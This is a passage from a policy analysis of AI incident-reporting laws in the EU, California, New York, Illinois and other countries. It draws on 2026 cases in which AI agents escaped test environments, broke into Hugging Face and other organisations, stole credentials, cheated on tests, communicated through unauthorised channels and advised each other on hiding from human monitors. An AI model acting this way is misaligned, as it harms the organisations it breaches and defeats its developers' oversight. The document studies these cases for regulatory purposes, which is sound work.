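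The first requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's models bypassed restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers, which looks like deception. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the models may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and that the public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's August account does little to settle the question. It describes agents communicating through channels that OpenAI had not authorised, and one agent reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". That agent apparently knew it might be breaking a rule, but knowingly breaking a rule is different from misleading the developer.

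The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, noting that OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking within a controlled environment, not to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. Their reading fits the statute better, because the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which refers to the deception. On the broader reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that happened during a test, including the failures it least expected.

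Arnold and Llerena think the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. The breach did limited financial damage and injured nobody, which is far short of mass casualties. They add that most capability improvements increase the possible consequences of a model's actions, and not every improvement can count as an incident.

They may be too generous to the developer here. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by what the model does, and the conduct it lists includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. The models did both, though on a small scale. OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented" and said it implied that abilities seen in tests also work against real systems. That is close to an admission that the event demonstrated an increased risk. But the statute sets no baseline, so nobody can say how large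 an increase must be to count as material.

Even so, their conclusion is reasonable, because the state would have to establish every element and the evidence of deception is thin. Suppose a lawyer thinks that each of the three elements is 60% likely to be met, and that they are independent. The probability that all three are met is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22%.

In practice the conditions are probably correlated to some extent, which would raise the figure. But a company's lawyers could still advise in good faith that an event does not have to be reported, even if it probably satisfies each condition individually.

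The other cases fail for different reasons. Anthropic's models mostly believed the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. One recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on, which is troubling, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests it tried to mislead Anthropic. The wiki agents come closer to deception, since they shared advice on hiding from human monitors. But it is difficult to argue that messages on an obscure wiki demonstrate a materially greater risk of mass death or a billion dollars in damage. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

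The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, has the same weakness. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require reports of events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, or a loss of control, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of why the law was needed, but that breach happened during structured testing. The draft dates from 13 July, before the breach became public, so the sponsors did not write it with this case in mind.

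### Was the breach reportable in the EU?

According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), a Lawfare article, the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the EU AI Act, but future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office. Whether the law required this depends on whether the Act covers the kind of harm that occurred and the models that caused it.

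The harm is easier to establish under the Code of Practice than under Article 3(49). Copying data and stealing credentials could amount to serious harm to property, but the factors in the draft guidance on high-risk systems, such as how important the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is, suit a wrecked machine better than a copied file. If the intrusion had exposed personal data, it might also have infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Code avoids these difficulties because it names cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has signed the Code, but a company that has not, such as Meta, would have more room to argue that a similar break-in was not a serious incident.

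It is harder to settle whether the Act covers the models, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models and prototypes that have not reached the market. OpenAI's prototype, which did most of the damage, was never meant to be put on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese commentary, analyzes these definitions and concludes that the Act's duties, including incident reporting, apply only to models on the market.

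GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement therefore matters because the model was already available to the public. OpenAI says the model reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private data from Hugging Face, so a regulator can point to a marketed model that took part in the breach. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument that it owed no report, even though Hugging Face would have suffered nearly the same harm.

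The European Commission rejects the narrow reading. It told Soares that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies that a model kept in-house may still fall under the Act. One of the Act's recitals supports this broader reading, since it calls for a report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. The Code's commitments also apply across a model's lifecycle, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

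The lifecycle argument is strongest for a model that a company eventually sells, because the company can't escape a duty by pointing out that the accident happened a month before launch. It is weaker for a prototype that never goes on sale, because the definition's exclusion seems to apply for the prototype's whole life. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office's powers reach before a model's release. A developer whose unreleased model breaks into a company's systems therefore has a respectable legal argument for not reporting the incident, at least until a court rejects it.

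SB 53 doesn't have this problem, because it covers unreleased frontier models. But it would require a report of such a break-in only if someone was injured, the damage was catastrophic, or the fourth category applied. A break-in by an unreleased model that steals data without deceiving its developer might not be reportable under either law.

In the wiki case, it is unclear whether anyone suffered serious harm. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nothing was stolen and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, nevertheless classifies the takeover as an incident because it harmed property and disrupted an online community. An AI system wrote the entry and dated the events to 2024, so it carries little authority. But the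 classification is plausible, since volunteers had to clean up a site that agents had filled with messages. The OECD's definitions count any such harm as an incident, while Article 3(49) requires harm to property to be serious.

OpenAI filed a report about the wiki with the Commission anyway. This does not show that it had to, because a cautious company may report an event that falls below the threshold, and the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident in May, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Soares says the Act required one, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which broke the story, notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be to be reportable. In late August, after the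 first of the summer's incidents, the Commission confirmed that it had sent AI providers its first formal requests for information, according to Huxiu.

### The dispute over near misses

The European Commission says Article 73 aims to detect risks early. A reporting duty that begins only after a death or a serious loss is poorly suited to that aim, and many people who study AI incidents want developers to report near misses as well.

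The Hugging Face case is some of the best evidence for reporting duties that do not depend on harm. OpenAI reported in August that an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, and models reaching the internet when they should not have. The attack on Hugging Face came about six weeks later. As far as is known, nobody outside OpenAI had been harmed in May, so a harm-based duty would not have applied. If OpenAI had been required to report what the team saw, a regulator could have asked how it had fixed the problem before testing resumed, and other developers could have checked their own test environments. Anthropic's earliest incident dates to April and went unnoticed until July.

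A serious difficulty with this argument is that OpenAI already had the information and did not act on it adequately. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. A reporting duty might have helped by requiring the company to send such warning signs to someone responsible for judging them, but only if it described reportable events in terms that an engineer who saw the signs could recognise.

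The usual objection to near-miss reporting is that it would produce too many reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt counted as a near miss, an agency with a few dozen staff could receive thousands of reports a month and overlook the important ones. The number of reports depends on how a near miss is defined. Anthropic found unauthorised access to real organisations in 6 of 141,006 runs and could have covered them in three reports. If 1% of the same runs had involved an attempt to cheat, a duty to report each attempt would have produced about 1,400 reports.

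Reporting also takes money and attention, often while a company's security staff are trying to stop an attack. Arnold and Llerena accept this and suggest several ways to reduce the burden. A developer could send a short notice first and a full report after it has dealt with the problem. It could report less urgent events periodically, and the law could allow it to anonymise and combine them. Confidentiality rules would protect trade secrets and could also protect victims. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to avoid exposing the organisations that its models had attacked.

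A harder problem is that companies find near misses only if they look for them. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts, and then told the public about intrusions that the victims had missed. If each discovery had led to a fine, the next company might not review its records. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar danger with risk assessments. If a company must report only when it carries out an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer or worse ones. A duty to report near misses therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor and some assurance that honest reports will not be used mainly to punish. Aviation regulators have long offered pilots such protection.

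*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) observes that existing proposals make conflicting design choices and pursue different policy goals. Much of the dispute over near misses comes from this difference in goals. People who want to hold companies accountable will prefer a short list of grave events, public reports and penalties, while people who want to learn how models fail will prefer a longer list and confidential reports. A law can serve both goals by setting up a separate reporting channel for each.

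On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary alternative, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes it as a new process for reporting safety issues within the company. The framework goes further than any American law in covering behaviour that did no damage. But it appeared less than two weeks after Reuters exposed the wiki takeover, OpenAI can change it at any time, and it does not bind other developers.

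A fairly modest legal duty could have covered the events of 2026. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report information that is unexpected, that indicates advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, or that reveals safety failures. This is the right information to ask for, but "unexpected" is nearly as hard to define as "deception", and a developer could always say that it had foreseen something similar. A better rule would name events that people can observe without guessing at a model's intentions. It could require a prompt report, whether or not anyone is harmed, whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a computer system outside the company, someone steals a frontier model's weights, or a model disables the monitoring it is supposed to run under. American medical device law already has a similar rule for dangerous malfunctions.

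Lesser events, such as attempts to cheat that never leave the test environment, could go into a quarterly count. The count would show whether the behaviour was becoming more common, and nobody would have to write up each case.

By that standard, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic its three incidents. The wiki takeover is less certain, because anyone may edit a wiki, and OpenAI disputes that its agents' attempts to tamper with the site amounted to hacking. The list would also need an entry for agents that communicate through channels their developer has not authorised, which few legislators would have thought to add before September 2026. For this reason, Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have narrow powers to revise the list of reportable events, so that they can add unfamiliar kinds of failure without waiting for a new statute.

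## Deadlines, recipients and penalties in the EU and US states

A law can define reportable incidents well and still lead to no reports. To be enforceable, a reporting duty must specify the event that triggers it, the authority that must get the report, how long the company has to report, and the consequence of reporting late or not at all.

OpenAI's dealings with Australia show what can happen when a company decides for itself whom to notify and when. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation finished.

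A reporting duty without a stated deadline is hard to enforce. Suppose a company learns of an incident on 1 March and reports it on 10 April. If the law allows 15 days, an authority can prove the report was late from those two dates alone. If the law requires a report "without undue delay", the authority has to show that 40 days was longer than the company needed. That depends on how hard the incident was to understand and who knew what when, and the company holds nearly all the evidence. The company can reply that it spent the 40 days finding out what had happened, which will often be partly true.

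The vague standard's one advantage is that it can require a report within hours when the facts are obvious, whereas a company given 15 days may use all of them. The best drafting therefore combines the vague standard with a fixed deadline.

### Article 73: two, ten or fifteen days

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets the reporting deadlines for high-risk systems. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider must report an incident immediately after establishing that its system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of people's rights that affects several member states. If a hiring tool unlawfully marked down women, its provider would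 usually have 15 days to report it if this happened in one country, but might have only two if it happened in several.

Providers get more time to report a death than a power cut, probably because a failing grid can go on to endanger thousands of people, while doctors may need days to work out why a patient died. Providers can also meet a short deadline by sending an incomplete report and finishing it later.

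After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The rule makes sense for software because an engineer who quickly fixes a fault may also erase the only evidence of it. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the European Commission immediately.

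The reporting duty also applies to some systems before they go on sale. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 60 requires a provider that tests a high-risk system in real-world conditions to report serious incidents under Article 73. The provider must also reduce the danger at once or suspend the test.

Reports normally go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. Under Article 75(1a), added by the Omnibus, some providers must report to the AI Office instead (Council of the EU, 2026). These are mainly providers that built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, and those whose system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still receive reports about AI in regulated products and systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, among others.

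A firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model reports to a national authority, but the model's developer reports to the AI Office if it sells a hiring tool of its own. Reports about one developer's products therefore go to one place, where someone might notice that the same model keeps failing. The AI Office must then pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. But if the tool rejects applicants in Poland and the provider's European base is in Ireland, the AI Office must tell the Irish authority, and Article 75(1a) doesn't require anyone to tell the Polish one.

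The fines for breaching Article 73 are less clear than its deadlines. Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the provider duties listed in Article 16. That list omits Article 73 but includes the duty to run a quality management system, which must contain a procedure for reporting serious incidents. A provider with no such procedure clearly risks a fine up to that maximum, while one that has a procedure but misses a deadline probably faces whatever penalty its member state has set for other breaches of the Act.

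None of this will matter in practice until the high-risk rules begin in December 2027.

### "Without undue delay"

The duty that already applies is vaguer and states no fixed reporting period. Article 55(1)(c), as act legal quotes it, requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" the relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Providers must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Violations carry a fine on the same scale of €15 million or 3% of turnover.

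The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines for the companies that have signed it. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If a signatory learned on 1 March that someone had stolen its model's weights, the first report would be due by 6 March. If it resolved the incident on 1 May, the final report would be due by 30 June.

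The first report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. A root cause analysis can follow, along with any related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. The EU therefore receives near-miss data only as background to an incident that has already done serious harm. Signatories must keep the documentation for at least five years.

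The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. According to act legal, it lacks a clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, which will be awkward for an office that receives monthly updates on several incidents at once.

A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must file the same report under Article 55 but is not bound by these deadlines. The AI Office could still judge it against the Code, asking why it took 40 days when its competitors promise a first report in five. Even for a signatory, a missed deadline is probably only evidence of undue delay, since the Code is voluntary and fines are for breaching the Act. No court has ruled on either point.

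### Fifteen days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois

Unlike Article 55, California's SB 53 sets fixed reporting deadlines. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack. If the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer has only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. That authority doesn't have to be Cal OES, so the developer would need to work out whom to call during the emergency.

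The 15-day period starts when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", which may be later than when it discovers the event. Suppose a developer finds on 1 June that its agents have broken into another company, and concludes on 10 July that the agents also deceived it in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Its lawyers could argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only in July. Article 73 leaves a provider less room for this argument because it requires only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, though the provider can still dispute whether the harm was serious.

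The reporting form has to ask for only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Cal OES can ask for more, but the statutory minimum leaves out the cause and the remedy, and a developer could meet it in one paragraph. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of the law's implementation for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists how to triage incident information among the choices California has to make early on. An official with only those four answers would struggle to decide which incident to investigate first.

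New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger. Reports in Illinois go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Once these laws take effect, California's longer period will matter much less in practice. A developer covered in all three states will have to report to Illinois and New York up to 12 days before its California report is due, and will then have little reason to hold the California report back.

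| Duty | Recipient | Period | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | National authority where the incident occurred; AI Office for some providers | 2, 10 or 15 days | €15 million or 3% of turnover for the duties in Article 16; otherwise national rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
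| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | As under Article 55 | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, then updates and a final report | None of its own |
| California, SB 53 | Cal OES; another appropriate authority if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Office within the state's financial regulator | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
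| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general; another appropriate authority if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The US state fines are small for large developers. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million. A first violation in Illinois would cost it at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue, so it would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

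According to the law firm O'Melveny, California's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a start-up that trains a frontier model but has little revenue must report incidents but can't be fined for failing to.

### Employees as a second source

An authority can't penalise a company for failing to report an incident it has never heard of. All the reporting deadlines therefore depend on insiders being likely to disclose incidents that their company hides.

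Illinois prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or another specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from catastrophic risk. The protection covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers agents leaving each other secret messages may not be covered. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

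California's law has a similar restriction. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. "Illusion" is a little strong, since California's general employment law also protects workers who report that their employer has broken the law. But a worker who sees something alarming often can't tell whether it was illegal, and SB 53's trigger is complicated enough that a lawyer may not know either.

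The EU's whistleblower protections are broader. The AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and that directive also protects contractors and former staff. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models.

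### What OpenAI has filed in Brussels

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It had connected the activity to its models on 20 July, so the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach would have fallen on 25 July.

Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported its agents' takeover of the German wiki on time. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when, according to TNW. OpenAI officials had known about the takeover for weeks before Reuters exposed it on 4 September. If the takeover was a serious incident and OpenAI reported it only after the exposure, it almost certainly missed the Code's limit, whether five days or 15. If OpenAI reported it as soon as its officials understood what had happened, it may have complied.

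Two news organisations that follow the Commission closely disagree on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not, while TNW, citing Reuters, wrote that Regnier had confirmed the report. Regnier's confirmation is the better evidence because it comes from a named official at the institution that would have received the report.

OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. It says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm researchers' claims that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly. That is plausible, although a report on the wiki incident, where nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, would suggest a broader interpretation.

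### The AI Office starts asking

The AI Office can act without waiting for companies to report. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. A request under Article 91 must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It therefore provides the fixed deadline that Article 55 lacks, but only once the AI Office knows enough to make a request.

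The European Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that their title, "Simple request for information", understated their importance. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

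The AI Office also sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the summer's break-ins after judging the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient, Constantin writes, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

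The first of these questions is the most revealing, because a regulator with a working reporting system should already know roughly how many serious incidents each company has had. Either the AI Office suspected that it had not heard about all of them, or it wanted to know about events that the companies did not consider serious enough to report. In both cases, it was using its power to ask questions to make up for a weak duty to report.

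Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, but a Commission spokesperson said in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. Four months after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office has announced no fine for a late or missing report. That is not especially slow for a regulator facing a contested legal question, but it means nobody yet knows how long a delay has to be before it is "undue".

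### Has anyone reported to California?

No public information shows that any developer has filed a critical safety incident report in California. According to its page on the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Cal OES runs an online portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. It must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

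At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

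Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the known breakouts has clearly met the state-law definition. If they are right, a lack of reports to Cal OES could mean that developers are complying fully or that they are quietly deciding arguable cases in their own favour, and the state has few means of telling which.

The first official figures are due on 1 January 2027, when Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, shows no summary filed so far. If the summary records no incidents, Bauer-Kahan's doubt will remain. If it records one or two, Cal OES will have trouble describing them without identifying the company, because so few developers train models of this size,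 and it may have to leave out the details that would make the summary useful.

### Who gets to read the reports

California exempts incident reports from its Public Records Act, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The EU AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what companies submit under Article 55.

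There are good reasons to keep incident reports secret. A full report on how agents escaped a test environment could also be used as instructions for escaping one. It may identify victims who have not yet repaired their systems. A company will probably write more frankly if its competitors, the press and the lawyers of anyone it has harmed can't read the report.

Confidentiality does less to encourage frank reporting than it seems to, because a report can reach the authority that penalises the company. California allows Cal OES to share reports within the state government, and the state's attorney general brings the cases. In the EU, the AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the Act. The Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing helps a little, but the AI Office can still act on what it reads. A company that worries about this needs some protection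 from penalties, which confidentiality doesn't provide. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from a research centre on AI governance, proposes trying out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. A careless company could use a safe harbour to escape a deserved fine, so the protection should cover the act of reporting and not the conduct that caused the incident.

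Secrecy can also keep other developers from discovering similar incidents. If OpenAI had told only the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026, Anthropic would have had no reason to search its own test records when it did, and its three intrusions might have stayed undiscovered. The AI Office could have warned other developers itself, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident across the industry.

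Publication can also harm the public if it makes companies report less, and there isn't yet enough experience with AI reporting to measure the size of that effect. But authorities can avoid much of the conflict by treating different parts of a report differently. They could keep the technical account confidential and warn other developers who may have the same weakness. Within weeks, they could publish a few basic facts: the company, the type of incident, the date the company discovered it, the date the report arrived, and whether the case is still open. They could withhold even these for a time if publishing them would expose a victim or hamper an investigation.

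The two dates alone would let anyone check whether a company had met its deadline, and they seem unlikely to reveal a trade secret. The Commission may well have had a better reason for withholding the date of the wiki report, but it has not given one publicly.

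## Reporting rules in other countries

A model can injure people outside its developer's country, and most countries have no law like Article 73 or SB 53. A few have set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Others rely on existing channels for reporting cyberattacks, suspicious payments or leaked data, and many have neither kind.

The fullest comparison is Schwab and colleagues' August 2026 mapping of twenty jurisdictions, which excludes the United States and China. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious AI incidents, and confirmed 78 cases where no such provision existed.

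### How to read the 78 absences

The 78 absences are database entries rather than countries, and each entry seems to be a single document. The study covered 101 laws, guidelines and strategies, and if 78 of them contain nothing on reporting, the other 23 contain the 27 provisions. On that reading, the figure mainly shows that few documents about AI deal with incidents. A country could have a working reporting duty in one statute and still add ten absences to the total because ten of its strategies don't mention reporting.

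Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no provision of their own on reporting serious AI incidents: Canada, Chile, France, Germany, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. EU law applies directly in France and Germany.

The mapping counted only provisions that respond to serious harm that has already happened. A country recorded as having no reporting duty may therefore have one for near misses. The mapping also excluded general duties, such as those in privacy law.

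Most of the 27 provisions would be hard to enforce. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report, and only six set a fixed period for reporting. Three have both a stated consequence and a fixed period: Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the amendment that sends some of those reports to the AI Office, and a Brazilian rule for courts. Nine provisions are addressed to AI providers, but only three of these are binding, all of them in EU law.

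Within this sample, no provider outside the EU has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents. California and Vietnam, which are not in the sample, both impose such a duty.

| Jurisdiction | Where reports go | Who reports | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | A channel for AI used in the courts | Courts | Binding; the general AI bill has not passed |
| Japan | A channel for AI that the government buys | Public bodies and their suppliers | Procurement guideline |
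| Kenya, Singapore | A planned channel for AI | Nobody yet | Strategy or guidance |
| India | Mainly the cybersecurity agency and authorities for online content | Mainly organisations hit by cyber incidents, and online platforms | Mostly guidance; binding for platforms |
| Israel | Mainly existing channels for financial crime and privacy | Financial bodies and deployers | Guidance |
| South Korea | The financial supervisor | Financial companies | Voluntary guidelines |
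| Australia, United Kingdom | No working channel for AI | Developers, in some guidance | Non-binding |
| Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, UAE | None | Nobody | None |

### Brazil, Japan and Vietnam built channels for AI

Brazil's rule comes from the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts. If generative AI causes an adverse event in the judiciary, such as inventing a precedent that decides a case, the court has 72 hours to report it, and the council can order corrective action. The rule covers only the judiciary, so it would not require a Brazilian hospital to report a chatbot that invents a treatment.

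PL 2338/2023, a general AI bill that has been before the legislature for more than three years, would extend reporting to providers. Article 42 leaves the reporting deadline to an authority that has not yet set one, so if the bill passes, providers would at first have to report without a fixed deadline.

Japan's rules also cover only the government's use of AI. A 2026 procurement guideline requires public bodies to report incidents involving the generative AI they use, and places a similar requirement on the companies that supply it. The guideline is not law, but a supplier that ignores it risks losing its customer. This gives Japan some influence over foreign developers that want government contracts, even though it has no statute to regulate them.

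Schwab and colleagues are sceptical of such arrangements because a state that reports to itself creates a record but doesn't make anyone outside government accountable. This is a fair criticism of secrecy, but the record can still help. If a ministry in Tokyo learns that another ministry's chatbot has been giving citizens wrong tax advice, it can check its own chatbot before the next tax season.

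Some of the other purpose-built channels have not been built. Eight of the 27 provisions give the task to a public authority, but six of those are only promises to build a reporting system or recommendations that someone build one. Kenya's is in its 2025 national strategy, and Singapore's is in a framework for generative AI.

Vietnam, which the mapping did not cover, went further. Its Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to notify the authorities of serious incidents and to fix, suspend or withdraw the system. Deployers and users must record and report incidents. The duty covers AI systems generally, with no compute threshold like California's, so a small company's chatbot can fall under it. The law's effect will depend largely on the details the government sets by decree and on whether it has enough staff to read the reports.

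### China reports content and cyber incidents

As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. China's mandate is part of its 2023 measures on generative AI services, which also require a security assessment before launch. Providers must give users a way to report problems and must report "illegal content" to the government.

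This duty covers only illegal content. A provider has to report a chatbot that produces banned political material, even if nobody is harmed, but the duty does not apply when an AI agent deletes a company's customer records. Bad medical advice is a borderline case. The measures prohibit false and harmful information, so a regulator could treat a dangerous answer as illegal content, but a provider could reasonably read the term as referring to rumours and propaganda.

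Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025, might require the deleted records to be reported. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident, and most other network operators have four. The rules apply whatever caused the damage, so they can cover an AI agent's mistake as well as a hacker's attack.

But the duty falls on whoever runs the damaged network. If a developer's agent broke into a power company, the power company would have to report it, assuming it noticed. The developer might know much more about what the agent did and why, but these rules would not necessarily require it to report anything. Cybersecurity reporting rules elsewhere have the same limitation. This matters a great deal for incidents like those of 2026, because the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact about its models' intrusions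 had not noticed them and so could not have reported them.

### India, Israel and South Korea use existing channels

India has five reporting provisions, as many as the EU, and three of them use existing channels. The best known is from CERT-In, the national agency for responding to cyber incidents. Since 2022 it has required organisations to report many kinds of incident, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours of noticing them. Two newer CERT-In guidelines repeat the six-hour deadline, and India now lists AI-assisted attacks among the incidents it applies to.

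CERT-In's six-hour deadline is shorter than any in the EU AI Act or the American frontier AI laws, but it applies to attacks. It doesn't cover harm caused by an AI system that was running normally and that nobody had attacked, because that isn't a cyber incident.

India's 2026 rules for intermediaries, the platforms and services that carry other people's content, are narrower still. A platform must report material connected to an offence if another statute already requires that offence to be reported. A platform that fails to act can lose its protection from liability for what users post. According to Schwab and colleagues, this reporting duty is the only binding one in their sample outside the EU that applies to private companies, and it sets no reporting period. The short deadlines in the same rules are for taking material down.

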